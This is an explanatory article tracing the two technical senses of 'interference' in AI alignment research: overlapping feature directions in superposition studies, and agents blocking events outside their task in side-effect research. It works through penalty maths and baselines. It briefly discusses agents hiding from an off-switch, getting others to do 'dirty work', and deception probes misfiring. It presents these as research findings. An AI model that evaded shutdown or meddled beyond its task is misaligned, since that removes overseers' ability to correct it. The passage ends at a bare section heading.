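# "Interference" in AI alignment: the history of one word with two meanings

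## The two meanings and the older uses of the word

In AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, "interference" has two technical meanings. One belongs to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. The other belongs to work on side effects, where researchers look for ways to stop an AI system from disturbing things that its task gives it no reason to disturb.

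For the first meaning, suppose that a language model represents French text by one direction in its internal state and legal language by another, and that the angle between them is slightly less than a right angle. When the model processes a French recipe, the feature for French is active, and because the directions overlap, the feature for legal language looks slightly active too. For the second, suppose that a robot's reward drops whenever something irreversible happens nearby, and a diner in the same room is eating sushi. Eating is irreversible, so the robot takes the plate away to keep its reward from dropping.

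The two meanings can be called feature interference and agent interference. Feature interference occurs when features stored in overlapping directions inside a network affect each other's readings. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) described it in a study of very small networks, done mostly at the AI company Anthropic. Agent interference occurs when an agent departs from the default course of action for a purpose other than its task. This definition follows *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020), a paper from the AI company DeepMind.

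### Features, directions and overlap

When a neural network runs, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. The list is called an activation vector, and a list of 768 numbers is a point in 768-dimensional space. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. In *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, Neel Nanda gives examples such as "this text is Python code" and concedes that the idea is fuzzy.

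Interpretability researchers commonly assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. If two features have strengths x₁ and x₂ and directions W₁ and W₂, together they contribute x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ to the activation vector. A later layer can read off a feature by taking the dot product of this vector with the feature's direction, which means multiplying the two entry by entry and adding the results. The dot product of two directions of length 1 measures their overlap. It is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

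A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another. Superposition means storing more than n features, so their directions cannot all be at right angles. Nanda points out that a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and only 768 dimensions to represent them almost has to do this.

Elhage and colleagues trained a network to represent five features in two dimensions. When each feature was active on only 5 percent of inputs, the five directions formed a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart. If all directions have length 1 and only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, the readings are 1 for feature 1, 0.31 for each of its neighbours and −0.81 for each of the two features across from it, so all four inactive features have nonzero readings.

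A ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, removes both readings of −0.81. Subtracting 0.31 before applying the ReLU also removes the neighbours' readings, but it lowers the true reading to 0.69.

Errors can arise when two features are active together. If features 1 and 3 are active, each reduces the other's reading to 0.19, while feature 2, which lies between them and is inactive, reads 0.62. Subtracting 0.31 and applying the ReLU then leaves only the inactive feature with a nonzero reading. The arrangement is tolerable because features are rarely active together. If the five features are independent and each is active 5 percent of the time, two or more are active on about 2 percent of inputs, compared with roughly 20 percent for exactly one.

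### Agents, penalties and baselines

In the other literature, an agent is a program that repeatedly observes the state of its surroundings and picks an action. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. Its reward is a number it collects as it acts and learns to make as large as possible.

On the podcast AXRP (2021), Victoria Krakovna described a side effect as an impact on the environment that is unnecessary for achieving the agent's objective. Her example was an agent that has to cross a room with a vase in the middle. The direct path breaks the vase, but the agent could walk around it. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) observed in *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability* that breaking eggs to make an omelette is just as irreversible as breaking a vase, but the task requires it.

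An impact penalty discourages side effects without requiring the designer to list them. The agent receives r − βd, where r is the reward for the task, d is the distance between the present state of the world and some baseline, and β sets how much that distance matters.

The choice of baseline matters a great deal. The simplest baseline is the state in which the agent started, but the world also changes on its own, and this baseline penalizes the agent for every change, whoever caused it. Suppose the agent loses 10 points if the diner eats the sushi and 2 points for walking to the diner's table. It ends up 8 points better off by taking the plate away. In 2018 Krakovna and colleagues argued instead for an inaction baseline, which Armstrong and Levinstein had used the year before. This baseline is the state the world would be in by now if nobody had deployed the agent. The diner eats the sushi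 in that world too, so the agent gets no penalty for leaving the plate alone.

Two years later Krakovna and colleagues defined interference relative to a baseline policy, a default course of action such as doing nothing. The definition also depends on the robot's purpose, so a robot waiter that clears tables is not interfering, even though it departs from doing nothing, because clearing tables is its job. The same arm movement could be interference in a robot with a different job.

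They also gave a test for an interference incentive, which is a property of the reward and can exist whether or not any agent acts on it. The test sets the task reward to zero and keeps only the extra term meant to prevent side effects. If some policy then scores higher than the baseline policy, the incentive exists.

### Older uses

Physicists, engineers and computer scientists used the word long before alignment researchers did. Thomas Young applied it to sound and light around 1800. When two waves meet, their displacements add, so two crests make a higher crest and a crest can cancel a trough. In telecommunications, interference is whatever disrupts a signal between sender and receiver, often a second signal on the same channel.

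Feature interference closely resembles this older use. Contributions from several features add up in one space, and a reading meant for one feature picks up part of the others, much as a radio picks up a second station. Elhage and colleagues treat "noise" and "interference" as near synonyms, and they distinguish positive interference from negative. They also compare their measure of interference, the sum of squared overlaps, with coherence, the largest single overlap. Coherence comes from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a mostly empty signal from few measurements. These similarities do not establish that the word came to interpretability from optics or radio. The use of the physicists' word "superposition" alongside it is at most weak evidence that it did.

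Machine-learning researchers are most likely to know the word from "catastrophic interference", also called catastrophic forgetting. McCloskey and Cohen in 1989, and Ratcliff in 1990, drew attention to the way neural networks tend to abruptly lose what they have learned when they learn something new. Here too, several things compete for the same storage. But catastrophic interference happens during training, as new learning overwrites old, whereas feature interference occurs every time a trained network runs, without any change to its weights.

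The two literatures have one documented connection. In *Superposition of many models into one*, Cheung, Terekhov and colleagues (2019) stored many complete models in a single set of parameters. Each could go through thousands of training steps "without significantly interfering with other models". Elhage and colleagues say that catastrophic forgetting motivated this work, and they regard it as closely related to their own. But they describe it as separate from the research that led to the superposition of features. That research began with words that have several senses and with neurons that respond to unrelated inputs.

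Engineers who merge models still use the word in a similar way. They combine several networks, each trained for its own task, into one, and attribute the lost accuracy to "task interference". *RanDeS* (2025), a paper on compressing many models into one, treats each specialised model as a shared pre-trained model plus a difference in weights. The merged model is the pre-trained model plus λ times the sum of all the differences. Recovering one model in full requires λ = 1, but raising λ also scales up the other models' differences, which are the interference. *RanDeS* proposes decorrelating these unwanted differences so that their sum shrinks.

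In computer security the word usually appears in the negative, as "noninterference", which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced in 1982 as a strict rule for machines that hold secrets. If a user without clearance enters the same inputs, they must get the same outputs, whatever users with clearance do on the machine.

The definition of agent interference, like Goguen and Meseguer's rule, compares what happens with and without some influence. But their rule concerns leaks of information and permits no influence, while an agent may change anything that its task requires. Krakovna and colleagues relate side effects to the frame problem, which McCarthy and Hayes described in 1969 as the problem of specifying everything that an action leaves unchanged, and do not trace them to security. Agent interference is probably closest to the ordinary English sense of the word, which is meddling.

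### How to tell which meaning a text intends

The quickest way to tell which meaning a text uses is to check what is interfering. If it is a feature, a direction or a weight, the text is about the inside of a network, and if it is an agent or a policy, the text is probably about side effects.

| Phrase | What happens | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "interference between features" | One stored feature alters the reading of another | Feature interference |
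| "interference weights" | Features have connections only because they share dimensions | Feature interference, seen in the weights |
| "interference behaviour" | An agent blocks an event that has nothing to do with its task | Agent interference |
| "interference incentive" | A reward favours departing from the baseline policy even with no task to do | Agent interference |
| "observation interference" | An AI assistant interferes with what a person can observe | Neither |
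| "task interference" | Merged models degrade one another | Neither |
| "catastrophic interference" | New learning overwrites old | Neither |
| "noninterference" | Secret activity leaves public outputs unchanged | Neither |

"Observation interference" is the hardest of these, because the term comes from alignment research and an agent does the interfering. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* mathematically models a person and an AI assistant who each see only part of the situation. It proves that the best possible assistant must sometimes interfere with what the person observes, even when an otherwise equivalent action would leave the person's view alone. It also discusses an "incentive to interfere". But the assistant is serving the shared objective of the game, and no impact penalty pushes it back towards a baseline. So when an agent does the interfering,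 it is worth also checking whether the agent is departing from a default course of action.

Texts on feature interference can also be confusing. *Signal in the Noise* studies pairs of features in small language models that are unrelated in meaning "yet exhibit interference". Its abstract also says that the researchers "intervene" on prompts, tokens, features and neurons. These interventions are experiments on a network that already contains the interference.

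The word "harmful" can mislead as well. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) allows for several definitions of "interference weights". A follow-up, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, defines them as connections that are "irrelevant or harmful to the model's behavior". A weight is harmful in this sense if removing it makes the network's predictions more accurate, but a reader who comes from AI safety may take the word to mean dangerous conduct.

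### Do people confuse the two?

There is no known published case of anyone confusing the two meanings. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) devote an appendix of *Mechanistic?* to confusing language in interpretability. They list "feature" and "illusion" as words that researchers overload or dispute, but they do not list "interference".

People have written about confusion over related words. Noah Topper's *Polysemanticity vs superposition*, a 2024 course project, tries to reconcile two definitions of "superposition". *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, distinguishes storing extra features from having one neuron respond to several unrelated things. Since people in this field publish corrections of this kind, the lack of one for "interference" is mild evidence that the word seldom confuses specialists. The evidence is only mild because a reader who misunderstands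 an abstract and moves on leaves no record of the confusion.

Newcomers are more likely to confuse the two meanings, and reference works may not help them. Nanda applies the word to features when explaining superposition. *An AI safety glossary for fellows students and newcomers* has no entry for interference, superposition or side effects. The glossary is weak evidence because it is a study aid that the forum LessWrong automatically rejected, but it was written for the people who might look the word up.

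Keyword searches can also return the wrong papers. Adding "alignment" to the query does not exclude the paper on observation interference, and adding "superposition" does not exclude *RanDeS*, whose full title contains that word. Adding "sparse features" is safer for the first meaning, and "side effects" or "baseline policy" for the second.

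## From 2018: agents that block changes they did not cause

Researchers described this behaviour before they had a noun for it. Krakovna (2018), in the June blog post *AI Safety*, warned against rewarding an agent for keeping its starting state reachable. Such an agent has a reason to prevent every irreversible event around it, including people eating their food. The post uses only the verb, describing a sushi restaurant where the agent "is not supposed to interfere".

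The post announced the paper on relative reachability by Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), which likewise describes the problem as one of preventing events. Where "interfere" does appear in the paper, it can mean something the agent should do. An agent whose task was to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt did "not interfere with the vase at all" once the penalty was high enough, and so failed the task. In March 2019 the researchers rewrote the paper and retitled it *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. They now named three bad incentives that a penalty can create: interference, offsetting (which they had also called "overcompensation") and magnitude insensitivity, where the agent's penalty for breaking a hundred vases is no larger than for breaking one.

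The noun is slightly older than that version. Krakovna listed "No interference incentive" among the properties of a good measure in *Measuring side effects*, a talk from January 2019. The slides are undated, but they cite the paper by its old title, and the Future of Life Institute filed them under February 2019. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) calls one of its tests "Interference". In this test, the agent should not stop a pallet on its way to a human. The paper first appeared in February 2019, but the current text seems to be a later revision, so it doesn't show who used the noun first.

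Turner had earlier used the word "clinginess" instead. *Towards a New Impact Measure*, a 2018 forum post, labels the restaurant test "Clinginess: Sushi", and its follow-up, *penalizing impact via attainable utility preservation*, still uses "Sushi clinginess". The talk is therefore the best candidate for the first use of "interference", though the word may already have been in use in online discussion. In 2020 Krakovna and colleagues credited the informal concept to their own 2019 version.

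### Why the baseline matters

In the penalty βd, relative reachability measures d, the distance between the present state s and a baseline state s′, by counting lost options:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The sum runs over every possible state x, and |S| is the number of them. In the simplest version, R(s; x) is 1 if the agent can get from s to x and 0 if it cannot. The distance d is then the share of all states that the agent could reach from the baseline but cannot reach from its current state.

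Suppose a small restaurant has 100 possible states, all reachable at the start, and the dish still exists in 50 of them. Once the customer eats the dish, those 50 states become permanently unreachable. If the baseline is the starting state, d rises to 0.5, and with β = 10 the agent loses 5 points at every later step. It can avoid this loss by taking the dish off the belt. Under the inaction baseline, the same 50 states are unreachable from both s and s′, so d is zero.

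Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a gridworld, a small board on which the agent moves one square at a time. After every move, a conveyor belt carries a sushi dish one square to the right, and a hungry human eats the dish if it reaches the end. The agent earns its reward at a goal square, which in the 2019 version it can reach in the same number of moves whether or not it pushes the dish off the belt.

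Scores are averages over 20 random seeds, on a scale where 1 is the best possible performance and 0 is that of an agent that takes the dish. With the starting state as baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility both scored 0. Attainable utility, a measure from Turner and colleagues, replaces reachability with the reward the agent could earn on a range of other tasks. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8, presumably because nothing in its reward favoured either of two equally long routes. Penalties with an inaction baseline were close to optimal. The agent did much better without the safety measure, so the measure caused the low scores.

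The unreachability penalty, which is 1 minus the reachability of the baseline state, did not cause interference even when the baseline was the starting state. The agent can never return to the starting state on this board, so the penalty is always at its maximum and taking the dish would not lower it.

Yet in 2018 a similar penalty, which used a policy for resetting the world to its starting state, led the agent to take the dish. That test had no goal square or reward, so the penalty alone guided the agent for 20 moves. This change of setup probably explains the different result, because such a penalty favours taking the dish only if doing so keeps the starting state easier to reach. Good behaviour in one gridworld is therefore weak evidence that a penalty is safe in others.

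An inaction baseline also does not necessarily give the agent a reason to leave the dish alone. In 2018 the agent with relative reachability sometimes pushed the dish off the belt by accident and then had no incentive to put it back, because relative reachability counts only lost options. Attainable utility counts gains as well as losses. Turner and colleagues chose this with shutdown in mind. An agent that hides from its off-switch keeps options it would otherwise lose, and a measure of losses alone would not penalize it for doing so.

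### Offsetting and the stepwise baseline

The inaction baseline has a different weakness, which appears if a vase replaces the dish and the agent earns a reward for taking it off the belt. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have fallen and broken. After the rescue, the world differs from the baseline, and the agent may incur a penalty for that difference at every step.

In the 2018 test, the rescue earned 50 points and an episode lasted 20 moves. If the penalty were 1 point for each move on which the vase's condition differed from the baseline, an agent that rescued the vase and kept it safe for the remaining 15 moves would finish with 35 points. An agent that put the vase back, so that its condition matched the baseline again after 3 moves, would finish with 47. Krakovna and colleagues observed this offsetting when the penalty was the plain distance between states. Relative reachability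 avoided it in that test because an intact vase takes no options away. In 2019 they found offsetting under the inaction baseline whenever the penalty for taking the vase off the belt was above zero.

Turner and colleagues proposed a stepwise inaction baseline, the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action. The agent is penalized only once for rescuing the vase, when it collects the reward. After that, an intact vase is the default, so the agent gains nothing by returning it to the belt. The agent also has no incentive to stop the customer from eating the sushi, since the customer eats it whether or not the agent skips its latest move.

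Comparing only the next state misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, it also breaks in the baseline. Both groups therefore used inaction rollouts, which simulate what would happen if the agent did nothing more, from both the current state and the baseline state. Krakovna and colleagues compared the two futures step by step, while Turner and colleagues compared them at a single later time.

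Even with rollouts, an agent can have no reason to prevent damage it has set in motion. Krakovna and colleagues showed this in 2020 with an agent that must leave a house to go to a shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The rollout penalizes the agent for the vase as soon as it opens the door, which it must do to get out. After that, a broken vase is the default, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. With a baseline that runs from the start of the episode, the vase stays intact in the comparison world, so the agent has a reason to close the door.

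Closing the door is a useful kind of offsetting, and a method that removes all offsetting removes it too, so they recommended going back to a baseline that runs from the start. They proposed handling the vase on the belt through the task reward, by rewarding the agent for every state in which the vase is intact instead of for taking it off the belt.

Turner had raised a different worry about such baselines. *Towards a New Impact Measure* predicts that a relative reachability agent "would be incredibly clingy", because its baseline drifts ever further from what actually happens. If people change their plans in response to the agent, the baseline doesn't include those changes, so they can count against the agent and give it a reason to prevent them. But if the penalty exempted everything that other people do, the agent could escape it by getting them to do its "dirty work", which Turner calls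 scapegoating.

### The formal definition

Until 2020 these researchers recognized interference by watching what an agent did on a board. The definition that Krakovna and colleagues then gave depends only on the reward. In place of a penalty, their agent receives an auxiliary reward for remaining able to do tasks that someone might set it later. Each future task i consists of reaching a particular state, and before the end of an episode the auxiliary reward in state s is

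r_aux(s) = β(1 − γ) Σ F(i) V_i(s)

Here F(i) is the probability that task i comes next, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. In a deterministic environment, V_i(s) is γⁿ if the agent needs n steps to reach the goal from s, and 0 if it cannot reach the goal. The test for an interference incentive sets the task reward to zero and compares policies by the total discounted auxiliary reward each collects from the starting state.

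Their smallest example has two states. Let x₀ be a world where the dish is still there and x₁ a world where someone has eaten it. The baseline policy lets the world move from x₀ to x₁, and nothing leads back. The alternative is to keep the world in x₀ for ever. Take γ = 0.99, β = 1 and equal odds for the two future tasks:

- In x₁ only one task is possible, so the reward per step is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005.
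- In x₀ both are possible, one of them a step away, so the reward per step is 0.01 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.99) = 0.00995.

Both policies start in x₀ and collect the same reward there, so that reward does not affect the comparison. With discounting, the later steps together are worth 99 times a single step. Staying in x₀ therefore earns 0.985 and the default earns 0.495, so the agent has an interference incentive. The odds need not be equal, since the incentive disappears only if the task of reaching x₀ has a probability of about 1 percent or less.

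The remedy uses the baseline policy to filter the future tasks. A simulated reference agent follows that policy during the current task, then both agents attempt the future task, and the real agent gets credit only once both have reached the goal. If they need n and n′ steps, the value of the task is γ raised to the larger number. In the example, the reference agent ends up in x₁ and can never reach x₀, so the task of reaching x₀ no longer counts. The value of staying in x₀ is now 99 × 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.490, slightly less than the 0.495 for the default.

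The general proof uses the same idea. The larger of n and n′ is at least n′, so no policy can collect more auxiliary reward than the baseline policy. But this holds only in deterministic worlds, where the same actions always have the same results.

Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a human who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10 percent of the time. The agent should leave the human alone in those cases and avoid breaking the vase itself in the other 90 percent. It cannot tell which case it is in from an average over all possible outcomes. They suggest comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise in the same run, with every chance event fixed, but concede that it is unclear how to do this outside a simulator.

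They also changed the sushi test so that interfering required a longer path to the goal. An agent that computed the auxiliary reward exactly still took the dish in every episode without the filter and in none with it. When a small neural network estimated the values instead, the filter reduced interference from 0.64 to 0.05 times per episode, averaged over 50 seeds. The filter did not change the number of side effects in the other tests, including one where the agent with the neural network broke a vase 0.12 times per episode with or without it. The remaining interference shows that the guarantee for exact values does not fully carry over to learned estimates, even on a board this simple.

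### When doing nothing is a poor comparison

All of this relies on a default course of action, which is easy to specify on a board with a "stay put" move. Krakovna noted in 2018 that such an action is not always available or meaningful, and the 2019 talk listed how to define inaction outside toy environments as an open question. Armstrong and Levinstein's version, in which nobody ever switches the agent on, is easy to describe in words but hard to write as a policy. The 2020 definition starts from a baseline policy that someone has already supplied.

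The outcome of doing nothing may also be terrible. Krakovna and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that if an agent is driving a car and doing nothing means a crash, it receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. A policy of smoothly following the road would be a better baseline, but it suits only that task. The stepwise baseline is especially prone to this problem because it compares each action with what would happen if the agent stopped steering at that moment. If the baseline instead assumes that the agent did nothing from before the journey, the car may still be in the garage, which avoids the crash but brings back the incentive to offset. Krakovna acknowledged these competing demands in the title of a 2020 forum post, *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*.

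In their paper of the same year, Krakovna and colleagues answered that a baseline need not be safe or desirable. Its role is to filter out events that the agent did not cause. By this view, a robot that stands by while a human driver heads for a collision has no side effect. Stopping the car would be interference, unless preventing accidents is part of the robot's task. This verdict seems wrong for the collision and right for the sushi. In both cases the agent blocks an irreversible event that someone else is about to cause, but the cases differ in what people want to happen.

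Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, put a similar problem to Krakovna in 2021. Almost anything an agent does will alter the weather a year later, and that probably should not count as a side effect, but deliberately steering a hurricane into a major city should. Filan asked whether any measure could distinguish these cases without drawing on human preferences. Krakovna thought that an impact measure probably could not be both useful and independent of values. Turner had been more hopeful in 2018, and *Towards a New Impact Measure* lists "value-agnostic" among the properties that attainable utility satisfies. If Krakovna is right, a baseline can remove the incentive to block other people's actions, but someone still has to decide which actions an agent ought to block.

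Other researchers have formalized related incentives without using the word "interference". *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) defines an instrumental control incentive, which applies to anything an agent has both a need and a means to influence. It applies to the sushi when a penalty makes the agent's reward depend on what happens to the sushi. The paper also defines a broader "impact incentive". Krakovna's test is narrower because it concerns only the extra reward meant to prevent side effects. An agent trained without that reward can still meddle in other people's affairs, but the test would not reveal why. It is unclear how widely researchers who study language-model agents have adopted the term.

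## 2022: the cost of storing overlapping features

In interpretability, "interference" took its technical meaning from an equation in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Elhage and colleagues split a small network's error into two parts and called one of them interference. It measures how much accuracy the network loses because its features' directions overlap. This let them compare the loss with the gain from storing more features and work out when overlap is worthwhile.

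The idea of superposition is older than *Toy Models of Superposition*. The September 2022 version traces it to polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, and cites *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on finding algorithms in a network's weights. The current version also credits Arora and colleagues, who studied the vectors that represent words and suggested that the vector for a word with several meanings may be a superposition of one vector per meaning. Gabriel Goh then explored the idea in other kinds of vectors.

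Earlier in 2022, many of the same researchers had reported indirect evidence in *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues). They changed the function that a language model's neurons apply, and more of the neurons became understandable. But this may have worked partly by hiding other features and making those even harder to interpret.

They still lacked an unambiguous demonstration. Nobody has a list of the features in a real network, so nobody can check whether those features outnumber its dimensions. Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem by using features they had invented.

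### The toy model

The network takes in a list of numbers, compresses it and tries to restore it:

1. The input x is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. Each number is zero with probability S, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1.
2. The network computes h = Wx, a shorter list of m numbers. Column i of the matrix W, written W_i, is the direction of feature i.
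3. It computes the reconstruction x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b). In other words, it reads off each feature with a dot product, adds a bias b_i and applies the ReLU.
4. The loss for each input is Σ I_i(x_i − x′_i)², where I_i is the importance of feature i. Training adjusts W and b to make the loss small.

This setup does not fix how many features the network should store. If W_i shrinks to zero, the network has dropped feature i. The features are mostly zero because most properties of real data are rare. For example, few words in a text refer to Martin Luther King.

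### Interference without a ReLU

Elhage and colleagues first considered the same network without the ReLU. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli had already analysed how such linear networks learn, and a small change to their result gives a loss proportional to

Σ I_i(1 − |W_i|²)² + Σ I_j(W_j · W_i)²

where the sum on the right runs over all ordered pairs of different features.

The terms come from the network's errors when feature i is 1 and all other features and the biases are 0. The network's reading for feature i is |W_i|², the squared length of its direction. It should be 1, so the error is 1 − |W_i|². The reading for any other feature j is W_j · W_i. It should be 0, so the error is W_j · W_i. Squaring these errors, weighting them by importance and summing over every choice of i gives the formula.

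Elhage and colleagues call the left-hand sum "feature benefit", although it is a cost that falls as the network represents more features. The right-hand sum is interference. In a linear network with m dimensions, storing more than m features never lowers the total cost, so the network can do no better than to store the m most important features, or the m most important combinations if the features are correlated.

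### What the ReLU changes

With the ReLU, the loss depends on how many features are active at once. Elhage and colleagues therefore split it into a part for inputs with no active features, a part for inputs with one, and so on. As sparsity approaches 1, inputs with two or more active features become so rare that the first two parts dominate. The part for empty inputs only penalizes positive biases. For one active feature with a value of 1, the loss becomes

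Σ I_i(1 − ReLU(|W_i|² + b_i))² + Σ I_j ReLU(W_j · W_i + b_j)²

Because the interference term now contains a ReLU, negative overlaps cost nothing, and a negative bias can cancel small positive ones.

### The pentagon as a worked example

The pentagon of five features in two dimensions shows how much difference this makes. This illustration applies the two formulas and is not a result from the paper. It assumes that all five features have an importance of 1, the biases are zero and each stored direction has length 1. Each feature is set to 1 in turn, and the errors are added up.

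The overlaps are again 0.309 between neighbours and −0.809 otherwise. Their squares are 0.0955 and 0.6545, so each feature contributes 2 × 0.0955 + 2 × 0.6545 = 1.5, and all five contribute 7.5. The ReLU removes the negative overlaps, so only neighbours count and the total falls to 5 × 2 × 0.0955 = 0.955. The table compares this with storing fewer features.

| Arrangement | Cost without ReLU | Cost with ReLU |
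|---|---|---|
| Two features at right angles, three dropped | 3 | 3 |
| Four features in two opposite pairs, one dropped | 5 | 1 |
| All five features in a pentagon | 7.5 | 0.955 |

Without the ReLU, dropping three of the five features works far better than storing them all. With the ReLU, storing all five works best, but only slightly better than storing four as two opposite pairs.

No other arrangement of five directions of length 1 would help the linear network. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives a lower bound of n(n − m)/m for the sum of squared overlaps, which is exactly 7.5 for five features in two dimensions. Shorter directions reduce interference but also weaken the true readings. At a squared length of 0.4, the pentagon's total cost falls to 3, which only equals the cost of dropping three features. By another bound in the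 survey, no linear readout can do better here.

A negative bias can remove the remaining 0.955, and longer directions can keep the true reading at 1. If each direction has squared length s and the bias is b, a lone feature at 1 reads correctly when s + b = 1, and its neighbours read 0 when 0.309s + b = 0. Solving these equations gives s = 1.447 and b = −0.447. With these values, the other four features all read 0 and no error remains.

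But the features in the toy model take values between 0 and 1, and the same bias applies to every value, so the bias that removes the interference also shrinks or erases weak signals. When a feature with a value of 0.5 is active alone, the network outputs 0.5 × 1.447 − 0.447 = 0.276, about half of what it should. If the value is below 0.309, the network outputs zero, as it would if the feature were absent.

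The best compromise leaves some interference in place. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) derived an exact formula for the loss when only one feature is active and its value is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They proved that a regular pentagon is a critical point of this loss, where the slope is zero in every direction. Each feature's vector has a squared length of 1.370, and the bias is −0.282. A lone feature at 0.5 now reads 0.40, much closer to its true value, but when a feature is at 1, each neighbour reads 0.14 instead of zero.

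Their formula gives an average squared error of 0.064 for the pentagon with zero bias, 0.032 for the pentagon that reproduces a lone 1 perfectly, and 0.016 for their own pentagon. Dropping three features, with zero biases, gives an error of 0.2. A network can therefore be at its most accurate while its features still interfere, so some interference in a trained network is not evidence that training went wrong.

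### How sparsity changes what the network stores

The trained networks followed the same pattern as the table. When Elhage and colleagues gave five features different importances and made them active all the time, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80 percent sparsity it stored four as two opposite pairs, and at 90 percent it stored all five in a pentagon.

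They also trained networks with 20 features and 5 dimensions, in which each feature was 70 percent as important as the one before. They measured the length of each feature's direction to see whether the network had stored it. The length is near 1 for a stored feature and near 0 for a dropped one. They then projected all the other features' directions onto that feature's direction and added up the squares to see whether it shared its space. A total of 1 or more means that some group of other features can produce as strong a reading along that direction as the feature itself.

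The linear network always stored the five most important features, whatever the sparsity. The ReLU network did the same when the features were always active. As features became active less often, it began to store extra ones in opposite pairs, starting with the less important features and leaving the most important at right angles to everything else. At high sparsity every stored feature overlapped with others, and positive interference and negative biases appeared together, as the formula would suggest. A larger version with 80 features in 20 dimensions gave similar results.

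The pentagon's shape also depends on how often each feature occurs. When Elhage and colleagues made one of the five features rarer, the other four moved towards it. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the network with the lowest loss dropped it and stored the other four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions.

If two features always occurred together, the trained networks tended to place them at right angles. When there was no room for that, the networks placed them side by side, so that each raised the output for the other. Features that never occurred together pointed in opposite directions, where the ReLU removes the interference.

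### The phase change with two features

To find out how suddenly superposition appears, Elhage and colleagues reduced the problem to two features in one dimension. They fixed the first feature's importance at 1, varied the second's from 0.1 to 10, and varied the probability that a feature is active from 1 down to 0.01. For each combination they trained ten networks, discarded the worst and averaged the rest.

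A network with two features and one dimension has three natural options: store only the first feature, store only the second, or store both in opposite directions, with W = [1, −1]. In the last case, the features cancel when they are equally active, producing the same value in that dimension as an empty input.

Shi and colleagues analyze a simplified version in which each feature is either 0 or 1 and is active with probability p. If both features have an importance of 1, storing only one gives an average loss of p, because the network misses the other whenever it is active. Storing both gives an average loss of 2p², because the network misses both when they are active together. At p = 0.05 the losses are 0.05 and 0.005, and storing both is better whenever p is below one half.

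This boundary depends on the features' importance. If the second feature has an importance of only 0.1, dropping it gives a loss of 0.1p and sharing gives a loss of 1.1p², so sharing is better only when p is below about 9 percent. If its importance is 10, the boundary is still about 9 percent, but above that the network should drop the first feature instead.

At such a boundary, two arrangements have equal loss, and the best arrangement switches directly from one to the other. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change, by analogy with water turning to ice, and found it in their trained networks and in exact calculations for the three choices.

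In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath, then at DeepMind, solved the two-feature case exactly for a model without biases. He found another arrangement, in which both features point the same way, each with a weight of about 0.71. He called this the "confused feature" regime, and it occurs when both features are important and often active. He also found that some transitions are gradual, which explains a blurry region in the original diagram. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that the diagram looks quite different with other activation functions.

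McGrath, Sachan and two researchers at OpenAI independently reproduced the basic results. The evidence that superposition occurs in these toy networks is therefore strong, but the exact boundaries depend on the choice of network and data.

### Why it matters for safety, and what may not generalize

Elhage and colleagues wanted a way to show that a model will never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive people. They thought a complete list of the model's features would help, but superposition makes such a list hard to compile. Interference also makes simpler checks less reliable. For example, someone might test for deception by measuring how closely a model's activations resemble those from known examples of deceptive behaviour. If the direction for deception overlaps with the direction for an unrelated feature, harmless text can get a high score.

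Interference may also make networks easier to attack. If many features each overlap slightly with an important one, an attacker can make small changes to all of them and greatly shift the important feature's reading. In the toy networks, vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled as superposition formed. The researchers hesitated to say how much this explains real networks' vulnerability, since other theories account for it without superposition.

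In "Toy Models of Superposition", Nelson Elhage and colleagues wrote that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks" from their results. They expected superposition itself to carry over but were much less sure about the pentagons and other shapes, which they said seemed "too elegant to be true".

Their main evidence from real networks was that polysemantic neurons exist, often in the same layer as neurons with a single clear meaning. This is weak evidence for interference because, as Shi and colleagues point out, two features can activate the same neuron without affecting each other's readings. This happens when the features' directions are at right angles to each other but turned 45 degrees from the neurons' axes.

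The image classifier InceptionV1 provides somewhat better evidence. Its later layers contain a larger share of polysemantic neurons and probably represent rarer features, such as a dog's floppy ear rather than a simple edge. The toy model predicts more superposition for rarer features, while rotation alone gives no reason to expect this trend. But nobody had measured how rare the features in those layers were. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) still treats the 2022 setup as the standard theoretical model, and notes that superposition cannot be measured exactly in real models because that requires knowing their true features.

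## 2023 to 2026: what counts as interference between features

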